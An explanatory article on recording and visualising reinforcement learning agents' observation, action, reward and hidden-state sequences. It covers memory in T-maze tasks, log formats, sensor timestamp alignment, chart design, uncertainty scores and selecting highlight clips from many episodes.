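# Visualising sensor and action sequences to interpret the behaviour of AI agents

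## Why one moment does not explain an agent's behaviour

An AI agent acts repeatedly in an environment and receives new information after each action. Examples include warehouse robots, programs that play video games, and language models that run searches and edit files to finish a task. People who build agents want to know why an agent acted as it did, most urgently when it has done something wrong. One way to find out is to plot the record of its run, which includes the inputs, the outputs and often the numbers inside the network. The order of the record matters because an agent's current action often depends on something it received many steps earlier, which a picture of the present moment leaves out.

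Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An *observation* is what the agent receives at one time step, such as a camera image, a set of joint angles or the output of a tool. An *action* is what it does at that step, such as a motor command, a game move or a tool call. The *policy* is the trained function that turns observations, and any memory of them, into actions. An *episode* is one complete run, and a *trajectory* is the time-ordered record of an episode. The simplest trajectory is an alternating list of observations and actions, $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots$ In practice, the log also contains rewards, positions and other saved data.

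A task has *partial observability* when the current observation does not contain everything the agent needs to choose well. A wall may block the view, a still image may not show how fast something is moving, or an opponent's plans may be unknown. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a task as partially observable when the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given only the current observation and action, differ from those given the whole history.

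A policy for such a task needs memory. The classic device is the *recurrent network*, which carries a vector of numbers, the *hidden state* $h$, from each step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

At step $t$, the network uses a function $f$ to merge the old hidden state $h$ with the new observation, then picks the action from the result. Earlier observations can affect the action only through $h$. LSTM and GRU are two common designs for $f$.

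### A light, a corridor and a junction

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a corridor. At step 1 a light comes on, at random, on its left or its right, and then goes out. From step 2 to step 10 the agent sees only bare corridor. At step 11 it reaches a junction that looks the same in every episode, and it should turn to the side where the light was. This is the T-maze task, which Bram Bakker used in 2001 to test long-term recall in LSTMs. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) presents a version in which a policy that remembers the cue has an expected return of 1.0, while the best policy without memory can only guess and has an expected return of 0.5.

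Here are four invented episodes, with the turns of a policy that remembers and of one that guesses.

| Episode | Light at step 1 | Observation at step 11 | Turn, remembering policy | Turn, guessing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | junction | left | right |
| 2 | right | junction | right | right |
| 3 | right | junction | right | left |
| 4 | left | junction | left | left |

Now plot the observation at the junction against the action taken there. Both policies give the same plot: one observation, with half the turns going left and half going right. Nothing in it explains the split, or even reveals that one policy is competent and the other is tossing a coin. Put time on one axis instead, with a row for each episode, and colour each cell by what the agent saw or did. For the remembering policy the first column now matches the last in every row. For the guessing policy it matches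 in half of them. Four rows are thin evidence, since a guesser would match all four by luck one time in sixteen, but twenty matching rows would happen by luck about once in a million. (A match is still only an association. To settle the matter one would switch the light and run the episode again.)

The recurrent equation explains this pattern. At step 11 the network computes $h_{11}$ from $h_{10}$ and the junction image. The image is always the same, so any difference between a left-turning and a right-turning episode must come from $h_{10}$. The corridor images are also the same, so the difference in $h_{10}$ must come from $h_9$, and so on back to $h_1$, when the network received the light signal. If the two versions of the hidden state become equal at any of these steps, they stay equal, and the agent can only guess which way to turn.

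A frame from the middle of the corridor is misleading in a less obvious way. At step 5 the agent moves forward whichever light it saw, so the observation seems to explain the action fully, but the network must be carrying one bit of information that it will need six steps later. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of stored information. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot arm gets an early cue about which way to grasp an object and where to place it, and then waits. The arm waits whichever of the four combinations was cued, so the current action requires no memory. The policy must still hold two bits until the grasp, one bit until the placement and none afterwards. Trained policies that passed the paper's test of sufficient memory carried 2.00 bits during the first wait.

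Looking inside the network at the right moment may not explain the behaviour either. Li and colleagues took a compressed readout from a GRU on the same two-bit task and found only 1.06 bits, because the unmeasured part of the hidden state also carried information about the history.

### How different networks hold the past

Recurrent networks and *state-space models*, such as Mamba, both carry forward a state whose size stays fixed however long the episode runs. They update it differently, and *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) points to the gates, the learned controls on what enters the state and what fades from it. An LSTM computes its gates from its previous state, so what it already holds can affect what it saves next. In the mostly linear models of that study, the gates depend only on a layer's input, so the same effect takes at least two layers, with the lower one passing a stored cue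 upwards. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also classes linear attention as a fixed-size method, despite its name. A standard *transformer* keeps an entry for every past step in its context and uses *attention* to weight those entries when it computes an output. *Priming* (2026) contrasts this exact record, which needs more resources as it gets longer, with the "fading memory" of a state-space model, which compresses everything into a fixed space and loses detail as the sequence grows. In the corridor, a recurrent network or a state-space model has to preserve the light through ten updates, whereas a transformer can fetch step 1 directly if it is still in the context. If the context holds only ten steps, it covers steps 2 to 11 at the junction and no longer includes the light. The useful picture is therefore the state over time for the first two kinds of network, and the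 weights over earlier steps for the transformer.

### Three reasons to draw the whole sequence

The cause of an action may lie many steps in the past. Ni and colleagues lengthened their corridor until the agent had to recall a cue from 1,500 steps earlier, and their transformer agents still solved the task. Their LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they did worse than guessing. The distance between cause and action can also vary. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a chain of T-mazes in which each corridor opens with a new cue that replaces the old one, and the corridors can vary in length at random. An analyst therefore can't explain every turn there by checking the observation ten steps earlier. An agent that turns the wrong way at the third junction may have forgotten the third cue or may still be acting on the second,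 and the analyst needs to see both cues and the turn in one picture to tell which.

An agent's reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, a tool for viewing an agent's memory, give the example of a car that is penalised when it hits a wall, although a series of earlier actions caused the crash. Researchers call the task of matching rewards to the actions behind them *credit assignment*.

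Ni and colleagues designed a version of the junction task in which the agent starts one step past the light and has to step back to see which side is lit. Stepping back brings no reward or penalty until the final turn, when it raises the expected return from 0.5 to 1.0. With a ten-step corridor, that turn comes at step 12. Someone who looked only at step 1 would see an agent walking away from its goal for no reward. The delay also makes the task harder to learn. Both the transformer and the LSTM agents failed once it reached 250 steps, although the same transformers could remember a cue for far longer. A long memory therefore does not imply that training has found the right early action. Plotting reward on the same time axis as the actions helps to distinguish a failure to remember the cue from a failure to learn that action.

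An agent's actions also change what it observes later, unlike a text classifier, whose label for one film review does not affect which review comes next. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates T-maze agents with different chances of losing their memory. With perfect memory, the agent looks at the cue once and goes straight to the correct end. With a 40 per cent chance of loss, it looks at the cue extra times, and with a 70 per cent chance, it goes back to check after it appears to have forgotten. With no memory, it skips the cue and guesses. In the log of the 70 per cent agent, the cue appears a second time because the agent forgot it, which a reader could not tell from that frame alone.

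An agent can even store memory outside its network. Li and colleagues warn that a policy may encode a cue in the agent's pose, and they probe for this. The junction agent could do the same by staying close to the left wall after seeing a left light. Its last observation before turning would then perfectly predict the turn. The explanation "it turned left because it was near the left wall" would be true but incomplete, because it omits the light that caused both the position and the turn.

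In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues observe that scoring the input features behind one action does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent would deal with the consequences. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an output. They instead treat the hidden state and the environment's state as a single system and follow the two together.

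### When a single frame is enough

One frame is enough to explain an action when the policy has no memory and the task is fully observed. Without memory, only the current observation can affect the action, and full observability means that this observation also contains whatever would make the action a good one. The guessing policy at the junction has no memory, but its task is only partially observed. Its frame therefore accounts for the guess but doesn't show why guessing was the best it could do.

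What counts as a frame depends on the policy's input. A single image from an Atari game does not show which way a ball is moving, so researchers usually treat a stack of four consecutive images as a full observation. For a memoryless policy with that input, the four images together are the frame to draw. Tao and colleagues describe a similar case in the game Battleship, where an agent that receives only "hit" or "miss" for its last shot must remember where it has fired. If it instead observes a grid of all its past hits and misses, it does not need memory, even though the ships remain hidden.

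A fully observed task has an optimal policy that needs no memory, but a trained network with memory may still use the past. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained seven kinds of memory network on games that exist in fully and partially observed versions. In the fully observed versions, only the current screen should matter, and the networks had a direct connection that bypassed memory. Even so, observations from the first two thirds of an episode had a marked influence on the networks' estimates of future reward. Adding noise to one past frame could also change which action the policy preferred later on. For agents with memory, it is therefore safer to draw the sequence even when the rules of the task imply that the current observation is enough.

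An agent's score is not enough to determine whether it uses memory. Tao and colleagues found that on some simulated walking tasks, recurrent agents given only part of the information outperformed memoryless agents given all of it, so other features of the network and its training evidently affected the result.

### How little visual work there is

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain and how. Of the 176 works that explain a whole policy, 88 make the policy readable, for example as a decision tree. Another 49 make the agent's task and surroundings readable, and 29 summarise behaviour through selected examples or scores. Only ten use visual analysis, the least studied of the four approaches. Five of the ten are interactive toolkits, three map a game-playing network's internal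 representations, and two plot measurements such as reward or confidence.

The count understates how many pictures the field produces. In Saulières's survey, he classifies 32 works on saliency maps as explanations of single actions, and 13 of the 29 summaries consist of short sequences chosen for a human viewer. Even allowing for this, the imbalance remains, with 90 works that explain individual actions and 13 that explain a particular sequence of them. He suspects the influence of research on classifiers, where a method normally explains either one decision or the whole model, with no sequence in between. There is also little evidence that the explanations help anyone, since only 55 of the 238 works squarely within the field included a study with users.

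## Recording an episode and drawing it on one time axis

In the T-maze, the agent's turn made sense once the light at step 1 and the turn at step 11 appeared in the same row. To draw that row, an analyst needs a log that records both events in order. Researchers have often discarded the order. Ramos, Girgin and colleagues introduced a format for such logs in *RLDS* (2021) and pointed out that many public datasets consisted of unordered pairs of states and actions. Those pairs are enough to train some algorithms, but not to reconstruct the episodes.

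### What to save at each step

A useful log has one row per decision, with these columns:

| Column | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Observation | The policy's input after any cropping or scaling, since the network received it in that form |
| Action | What the agent did |
| Action probabilities | How close the decision was |
| Reward | When the task paid or penalised the agent |
| Hidden state | What the network carried forward |
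| Simulator facts | Positions, health and other things the agent may be unable to observe |
| Resets | Where an episode starts and stops, and why it stopped |
| Timestamps | When each sensor took its reading, and when the reading arrived |

For DRLViz, Jaunet and colleagues recorded 20 episodes of an agent that collects items in the video game Doom. At each step they saved the camera image, the action probabilities, the memory vector (the agent's hidden state), the agent's position, orientation and health, and the items in its view. The memory vector's 128 numbers take 512 bytes at four bytes each, while one uncompressed colour image of 112 by 64 pixels takes 21,504 bytes. Saving the vector therefore adds about 2 per cent to the storage the images need, and leaving it out can mean running every episode again.

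The row for step $t$ should hold $h_t$, the state after the network has updated it with $o_t$, because the action $a_t$ depends on this state. If the logger saves the state before the update, every change in memory appears one step late.

The chosen action and the action probabilities need separate columns. Once trained, the Doom agent always takes its most probable action, but many agents draw an action at random according to the probabilities. These agents will sometimes take an action that had a probability of 5 per cent, and a reader without the probabilities could mistake it for the action the agent favoured.

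A recording may not mark where one episode ends and the next begins. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a public recording of a simulated four-legged robot, with 10,000 rows at 50 rows a second. The file joins ten episodes, but the column that should mark their ends is zero throughout. Singh located the boundaries by finding ten rows in which every joint speed and command is exactly zero. The published software cuts the file into windows of 40 rows, and 352 of the 9,961 windows join the end of one episode to the start of the next. Singh found no measurable harm from training on those windows. However, a person who plotted one would see the robot jump from mid-stride to a standing start in a fiftieth of a second, and might think the policy caused it.

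The log should also record why an episode ended. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026), a library of reinforcement learning datasets, stores a "termination" when the task itself ends and a "truncation" when something outside the task, such as a time limit, cuts the run short. It separates the two because a training algorithm that treats a time limit as a real ending will misjudge the value of the states before it. People reading charts need this distinction too, because the last frame does not show a failure if time ran out while the agent was walking towards its goal.

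Some information applies to the whole episode. Minari stores the random seed, environment settings and software versions so that someone with the same policy can regenerate the episode, provided they also fix the policy's own randomness. An analyst who forgot to save the hidden state can then rerun the episode and collect it. The software versions matter because physics simulators compute motion approximately, and a new release can change the path the same policy produces. A physical robot cannot repeat an episode exactly, so data missing from the first log cannot be recovered this way.

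### Putting every sensor on one clock

A game delivers one observation per step, but a robot's sensors run at different rates and their readings arrive with different delays. For example, a robot arm might have a camera running at 30 Hz, joint encoders (sensors that measure joint angles) running at 200 Hz, and a policy that makes ten decisions a second.

| Stream | Time between samples | Samples per policy step | Equivalent of a 50 ms delay |
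|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, 30 Hz | 33.3 ms | 3 | 1.5 frames |
| Joint encoders, 200 Hz | 5 ms | 20 | 10 readings |
| Policy, 10 Hz | 100 ms | 1 | half a step |

Suppose each image reaches the computer 50 ms after the camera took it, while encoder readings arrive at once. When the policy makes a decision at 1.000 s, the image from 0.967 s has not arrived, so the newest available image is from 0.933 s. The newest joint angles are from 1.000 s. The observation therefore combines an image and joint angles recorded 67 ms apart.

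Now suppose the logger stamps images when they arrive. It labels the image captured at 0.933 s as 0.983 s, so the chart places it beside encoder readings taken ten samples after it was captured. If that image shows a ball rolling into the arm, the encoders register the jolt at 0.935 s, but the chart shows the contact at 0.983 s. The arm then appears to move before the ball touches it, as if the arm had struck the ball.

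Correcting the labels to the time of capture puts the collision at the right time on the chart, but it can mislead a reader about what the policy had received. The corrected chart shows the ball touching the arm at 0.933 s, although the policy had no image of it until 0.983 s. An analyst needs capture times to explain what happened in the room and arrival times to explain a decision, so a log with both can serve either purpose.

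Real delays can exceed 50 ms. *Realtime-VLA V2* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured them on a lightweight robot arm with an off-the-shelf camera. The camera timestamped each image 55 ms after taking it, and the image arrived 33 ms after that, so it was 88 ms old on arrival. Joint readings lagged by 50 ms, so the computer had to match each new image with the joint reading reported 38 ms earlier. The arm also trailed its commanded position by about 150 ms, mostly because of the way its controller tracks a target.

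Yang and colleagues measured the delays without special equipment. For the camera, they filmed a strip of lights driven by the computer's clock and compared the time shown by the lights with the image's timestamp. For the arm, they made it sway in a smooth wave next to a screen and filmed both with a fast camera, such as the one in many phones. Three moving bars on the screen showed the current time, the arm's reported position and its commanded position. The shifts between the waves gave the delays to within about 5 ms. *FELT* (2026), a study of touch sensing for robots, used a QR code to time a consumer camera and its video cable, and found a delay of 0.315 s. In the example above, the encoder would take 63 readings during that delay, and the agent would make more than three decisions.

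Once the timestamps are right, putting the streams on one axis still requires a way to fill in values where a sensor has no reading. *Holding* repeats the last reading until a new one arrives. *Interpolation* draws a straight line between the readings before and after. *Nearest-sample matching* takes the reading closest in time. *FOMI* (2026), a device for teaching manual tasks to robots, uses nearest-sample matching to put data from a 100 Hz camera, a 120 Hz position tracker and 200 Hz encoders on a common 80 Hz timeline. The camera images are 10 ms apart, so the chosen image is at most 5 ms from the matching point on the timeline.

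Interpolation suits joint angles and other quantities that change smoothly, but it gives meaningless results for categories. If left is coded as 0, forward as 1 and right as 2, the midpoint between a left turn and a right turn is "forward", an action the agent never took. Compass headings also need care, because the plain average of 359 degrees and 1 degree is 180 degrees instead of 0. Both interpolation and nearest-sample matching can use readings taken after the moment being plotted. A few milliseconds rarely matter in a chart of movement, but in a chart of the information available to the policy, it is safer to hold the last value that had arrived.

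But holding makes a lost signal look like a steady one. *FOMI* flags any gap of more than 20 ms between images as lost frames, and *FELT* discards an episode if an image has no touch reading within 100 ms. A gap in the timestamps may also be a clock error, with no frames missing. *RoboMoCap* (2026), a dataset of human movement recorded with wearable cameras, distinguishes the two by comparing the motion visible in the images with the motion that a gyroscope measured. Frames are missing if the view turned as far as the gyroscope recorded over the whole gap, and the timestamp is wrong if the view turned only as far as it would in one normal interval.

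*RoboMoCap* keeps every stream at its original rate with its own timestamps. This is best for an archive because an analyst can resample the data for one chart and still have the originals for the next. The axis should show seconds rather than frames. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) notes that when robot datasets are mixed, sequences with the same number of frames can cover very different lengths of time.

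### Which action belongs to which observation

Misaligning a log's entries by one row can make an effect appear to come before its cause. The invented log below is from a self-driving car whose dashboard light comes on after the car brakes.

| Step | Observation | Action chosen in response | Action that led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear road, light off | drive | none |
| 2 | pedestrian, light off | brake | drive |
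| 3 | pedestrian, light on | brake | brake |
| 4 | clear road, light on | drive | brake |
| 5 | clear road, light off | drive | drive |

In the third column, the car brakes whenever there is a pedestrian, and the light makes no difference. In the fourth column, the braking matches the light perfectly and the pedestrian only half the time. Both columns are accurate, but someone who reads the fourth column as if it were the third will conclude that the car brakes because the light is on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) uses a brake light to show that a network learning to copy a driver can make the same mistake, since it can achieve a low error by using the light to decide when to brake.

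The robot recording that Singh audited follows the fourth column, with each state next to the command that produced it. Singh inferred this from the resets, where all twelve joint commands are exactly zero. A policy network would not output exact zeros, so they must fill a slot for which no earlier command existed. The published training code paired the rows correctly, but the evaluation code fed in each command one row late. This raised the model's prediction error by 55 per cent at one step ahead (95 per cent interval 26 to 93) and by 37 per cent at 32 steps.

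Singh also found that the commands ran four steps, or 80 ms, ahead of the joint angles, as expected, since motors take time to respond. An analyst can repeat this check on any robot log by sliding one curve along the other until they match best. The analyst will then see if the movement comes before the command, but will not catch a single-row slip like the one Singh found, because a lag of three or five steps looks as plausible as four.

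File formats differ in how they group observations, actions and rewards. A step in RLDS holds an observation, the action taken in response and the reward that followed. In the last step only the observation is valid, so a chart should leave the action blank rather than plot the number stored there. Simulators often group these values differently. In *dm_control* (2020), a set of simulated control tasks, each call returns a reward together with the next observation. If a programmer saves each pair as a row and adds the agent's next action, every reward ends up beside the action after the one that produced it. Ramos and colleagues provide tools to shift the columns between the two arrangements. Minari avoids this misalignment by storing observations and actions in separate lists. The Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards* explains that the list of observations is one longer than the list of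 actions, so that action $t$ falls between observation $t$ and observation $t+1$.

LeRobot, a robot learning library from Hugging Face, organises its data by camera frame. *LeRobot* (2026) reports that people had shared more than 16,000 datasets in the library's format by September 2025. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* describes the current version, which keeps joint states, actions and timestamps in tables and the images in separate video files. Each file usually contains many episodes, and separate metadata record where each one begins. The frame number in the table restarts at zero with every episode, but the video continues from one episode to the next. The developers of Daft, a data-processing library, note in their code that fetching images by this number works only for the first episode in each video, so they search by time instead.

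A LeRobot user can request earlier images by giving an offset in seconds. According to the documentation of Ray, another data library, each offset must be within 0.0001 s of a whole number of frames. At 30 Hz, an offset of 0.1 s is valid because it equals three frames. The 50 ms delay in the example equals one and a half frames, so the analyst can't correct it with an offset and has to change the timestamps instead.

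Converting between formats can lose a column. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a collection of robot tasks that require memory, comes in both RLDS and LeRobot formats, but the LeRobot version has no reward column, so plotting reward requires the RLDS files. The reward column's description suggests a single 1 at the end of each demonstration, but the stored values change at every step. A quick plot of each column will show mismatches like this.

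### Repeated actions and action chunks

One decision can last for several frames. Jaunet and colleagues trained their Doom agent with a *frame skip* of 4, so the policy chooses an action and the game repeats it for four frames. At that setting, an episode of 525 decisions spans 2,100 frames. A chart with one column per frame makes each decision look like four separate choices of the same action. A single block four frames wide, with a mark on the frame that the policy received, is clearer.

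Many robot policies predict a series of actions, called a *chunk*, from one observation. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice in vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output motor commands. The robot carries out the first part of a chunk of, say, 50 actions, discards the rest and starts again with a new observation. Wang and colleagues found that success first rises and then falls as the robot carries out more of each chunk. Frequent changes of plan make the motion unstable, while long stretches without a new image leave the robot slow to react.

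The current frame on a chart may therefore not have influenced the current action. *FOMI*'s policy predicts 50 actions from data sampled at 20 Hz, so a chunk covers 2.5 s, and its final action would be based on an observation nearly that old. An analyst can show this with a vertical line at the start of each chunk and a row for the age of the observation, which rises through the chunk and drops at each line. If a cup falls over mid-chunk and the arm carries on, this row shows whether the policy had received an image of the fall. The discarded actions are also worth saving, because where a new chunk differs sharply from the plan it replaces, something in the latest observation may have changed the policy's output.

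Computing a chunk also takes time. The policy in *Tacinf* (2026), a system for robots with touch sensors, runs at 20 Hz but takes 150 to 200 ms to produce its output, so three or four steps pass before the output is ready. The policy blends the predictions that overlapping chunks make for the same moment. Each motor command therefore comes from several observations, and the log should list them all.

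On a robot, "action" can mean the model's output, the command sent to the arm, or the arm's movement. Yang and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the commands so that the lagging arm follows the path the model intended. A chart of the commands therefore looks much more violent than a chart of the model's output or the arm's movement. The log should record all three under separate names, because a fault in the model's output points to the policy, while a fault that first appears in the movement points to the controller or the hardware.

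### Choosing a chart for each kind of data

A *line chart* suits a few quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, reward or the angles of one arm. It lets the reader judge exact values and slopes. Values that stay constant between decisions should be drawn as steps, because a sloping line would suggest a gradual change. Lines also combine well with shading. Yang and colleagues plot a shirt-folding robot's joint speeds over a background that is blue where the robot ran at triple speed and red where an operator had slowed it down, so the reader can compare the motion with the operator's intervention.

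When there are dozens of quantities, their lines tangle and a *heat map* works better. It gives each quantity a row, each time step a column and each value a colour. Jaunet and colleagues draw their 128 memory values this way, with blue for negative numbers, orange for positive ones and grey near zero. Colour makes it easy to spot when a block of activity starts or stops, but hard to read exact values. A heat map can also have too many rows to handle comfortably. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied a simulated robot that tilts a maze to roll a ball to its centre, using a network with 256 memory values. To reduce the number of rows, it first used principal component analysis, which replaces the original values with a smaller number of combinations that capture most of the variation. It then drew those combinations in order from the most variable to the least.

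For a handful of distinct actions, the simplest picture is a *coloured band*, a single strip with one colour per action, which makes long runs and rapid switching easy to see. The band shows only the action taken, so an action chosen with 99 per cent probability looks the same as one chosen with 30 per cent. A *stacked probability chart* shows this difference by giving each action a coloured layer whose thickness is its probability. The layers always add up to the same height. In the DRLViz study, an expert used such a chart to spot nearly 15 consecutive right turns and traced them to a dead end. The action of most interest should go at the bottom, because only that layer has a flat base. The other layers shift whenever those below them change, which makes their own changes harder to judge.

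Some questions concern place more than time. He and colleagues draw the ball's path on a plan of the maze and colour each part by the action taken there, so the reader can immediately see which way the robot tilts the maze at each place. But the path doesn't show timing. An agent that stands still for 50 steps leaves a single dot, and where a path crosses itself, the reader can't tell which visit came first. To show place and time together, He and colleagues also line up a row of small drawings under the heat map, each showing the ball's position and the tilt of the maze at that step. The number of drawings adjusts to the available width so that they don't overlap.

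A *shared time cursor* connects these views. In DRLViz, the user drags one vertical line across the heat map, the probability chart and the other timelines, and the camera image and the map move to the same step. Before this tool, the experts who advised on it replayed videos and printed out the network's internal values to search for unusual numbers. The cursor saves them from matching the videos to the values by hand, but it needs accurate timestamps. If a camera delay isn't corrected, the joint angles and the image at the line come from different moments.

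### How shrinking a chart can erase an event

A minute of readings from a 200 Hz encoder contains 12,000 values. On a chart 1,200 pixels wide, each column of pixels must represent ten of them. If a collision produces a spike that lasts for one reading, software that keeps only every tenth value has a nine in ten chance of missing it. If the software averages each group of ten instead, the spike shrinks to a tenth of its height and may look like noise. The software can keep the spike at full height by drawing a vertical line in each column from the smallest of the ten values to the largest.

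Heat maps have a similar problem with signs. A memory value that flips between −1 and +1 averages to zero and comes out grey, the colour of an inactive unit. Colouring each cell by the value furthest from zero avoids this. In an action band, giving each pixel the most common action removes every action that lasted a single step. Such actions can matter. When He and colleagues compared a run in which the ball rolled past its gate with a similar run in which it did not, they attributed the difference in the maze's tilt to one extra tilting action. An overview can mark rare actions with ticks above the band, and a zoomed view should use the original log.

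### Adding rows computed from the log

Raw positions and pixels are hard to compare with a network's behaviour, so analysts compute simpler rows from them. DRLViz has rows for the agent's health, when it picks up an item, whether an item is in view, the angle to that item, how much the agent's heading has varied and how uncertain its decision is. Most of these come from the simulator, which has exact positions for everything.

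"Item in view" is an example of such a row. The Doom agent has a 90-degree field of view. One way to compute the row is to subtract the agent's heading from the direction to the item. The row is 1 if the result lies between −45 and 45 degrees and no wall stands in between, and 0 otherwise. Placing the row above the action band lets the reader check whether the agent changes course when an item appears. The row describes the scene, not what the network detects, and the network may miss a distant item that covers only a few pixels. The sharp boundary can also mislead, because the row may switch between 0 and 1 when an item is near the edge of the view, even though the image barely changes.

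Each derived row depends on assumptions worth testing. Jaunet and colleagues measure the variation in heading over three consecutive steps and read high values as hesitation. But they point out that an agent stuck against a wall may try one action after another without turning, which leaves the variation low. The window's position also matters. If the value for step 10 uses the headings at steps 9, 10 and 11, the row can rise one step before the turn it describes, so the agent will seem to hesitate too early.

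### Testing a score for uncertainty

The uncertainty row in DRLViz shows why the formula behind a row needs checking. Jaunet and colleagues take the variance $V$ of the action probabilities and define

$$\text{ambiguity} = 1 - V$$

When all actions are equally likely, the variance is zero and the ambiguity is 1. They state that the variance lies between 0 and 1 because the probabilities add up to 1, and they label the scale from 0 for "sure" to 1 for "unsure". The true range is much narrower. For $n$ actions with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the mean probability is $1/n$ and the variance is

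$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^2 - \frac{1}{n^2}$$

The sum of the squares is largest when one action has all the probability, and it then equals 1. The maximum variance is therefore $(n-1)/n^2$. The Doom agent has five actions, which gives $4/25 = 0.16$, so its ambiguity can never fall below 0.84. (Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when it computes a variance. The maximum is then 0.2 and the lowest possible score 0.8.)

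A common alternative is *entropy*, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. Dividing it by its maximum gives a score that uses the whole range from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here an action with zero probability contributes nothing. The table compares the scores for five invented decisions.

| Probabilities of the five actions | $1 - V$ | $1 - V/0.16$ | Normalised entropy |
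|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.840 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, then 0.025 each | 0.878 | 0.234 | 0.29 |
| 0.7, then 0.075 each | 0.938 | 0.609 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.940 | 0.625 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 each | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

DRLViz gives an agent with 90 per cent of its probability on one action an uncertainty score of 0.878, which looks very unsure on a scale that supposedly starts at 0. On a chart 100 pixels high that runs from 0 to 1, every possible value for this agent falls within the top 16 pixels. Subtracting the variance from 1 still puts the peaks in the right places, so the chart shows when the agent was least certain, but not how uncertain it was. Scores also can't be compared between games with different numbers of actions, because the lowest possible value is 0.75 with two actions and about 0.95 with eighteen.

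Dividing the variance by its maximum, as in the third column, corrects the range without changing how the decisions rank. Using entropy can change the ranking. Under entropy, the agent with 70 per cent on one action counts as more uncertain than the agent split evenly between two, because the remaining 30 per cent is spread over four actions. The variance score ranks them the other way round by a small margin. Plotting the gap between the two highest probabilities is a simpler way to find moments when the two most likely actions have similar probabilities. The gap is 0 for the even split and 0.625 for the other agent. A gap of 0 does not necessarily mean the agent is in difficulty, since the two actions may be equally good ways around the same pillar.

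## Choosing, comparing and searching many episodes

A shared time cursor makes one episode readable, but testing a policy usually produces far more episodes than anyone can read. He et al. tested their maze-tilting robot in 120 simulated episodes of up to 400 frames each, for a maximum of 48,000 frames. An analyst has to choose which episodes to watch, line up the ones worth comparing, and check whether something seen in one episode also happened in others. Software can do much of this work, but every method ignores some differences between episodes, and an analyst who doesn't know which ones may miss a fault.

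### Scoring a moment by what is at stake

A common way to choose moments starts from *action values*. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The *state* is the whole situation at one step. Many agents learn estimates of these values during training. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

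$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A driver in a city may arrive at much the same time whether they take this turn or the next one, so the gap is small. At a motorway exit the gap is large, because missing the exit means a long detour.

HIGHLIGHTS uses this score to make a short video from many runs. In Amir and Amir's experiments, it ran an agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps each. At every step, it computes the importance of the current state. If the video has fewer than five clips, it adds a clip of that state. If the video is full, it adds the clip only if the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which it replaces. Each clip ends ten steps after the chosen state and uses the rest of its length for the lead-up. The algorithm then accepts no new state for 50 steps, so that clips don't overlap. Because of this pause, if importance climbs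 from 6 to 20 over a few steps, the algorithm may accept the state that scored 6, skip the one that scored 20, and give the clip a score of 6, which makes it easy to replace later.

The most important states in a game are often alike, so the five clips can all show the same kind of event. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the film and replaces that one if the new state scores higher for importance. This allows a less important but different moment to stay in the film.

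The choice of gap matters too. Here are three invented driving situations.

| Situation | Best action | Second best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Road beside a cliff | 10 | 10 | −50 | 60 | 0 |
| Motorway exit | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The gap between the best and worst action values ranks the cliff road first, because one available action is to drive over the edge, which no competent driver would consider. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, which gets worse as the number of actions grows. A later version of the score subtracts the second-best value instead and ranks the exit first, but it gives zero to any dangerous situation with two equally good escapes.

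Both scores also rely on the agent's own estimates. A badly trained agent may assign similar values to every action in a dangerous state, and the video will then leave out the moments that would have shown how badly it was trained.

For an agent with memory, the score is high when a choice affects the outcome, which may be long after the agent received the information it needs. In the T-maze, a policy that remembers the light has a value near 1 for the correct turn and near 0 for the wrong one, so the junction gets the highest score. The score is low when the light comes on because no action matters much then. A 40-step clip of the junction is long enough to include the light if the corridor is ten steps long, but would show only bare walls and a turn if the corridor were 1,500 steps long.

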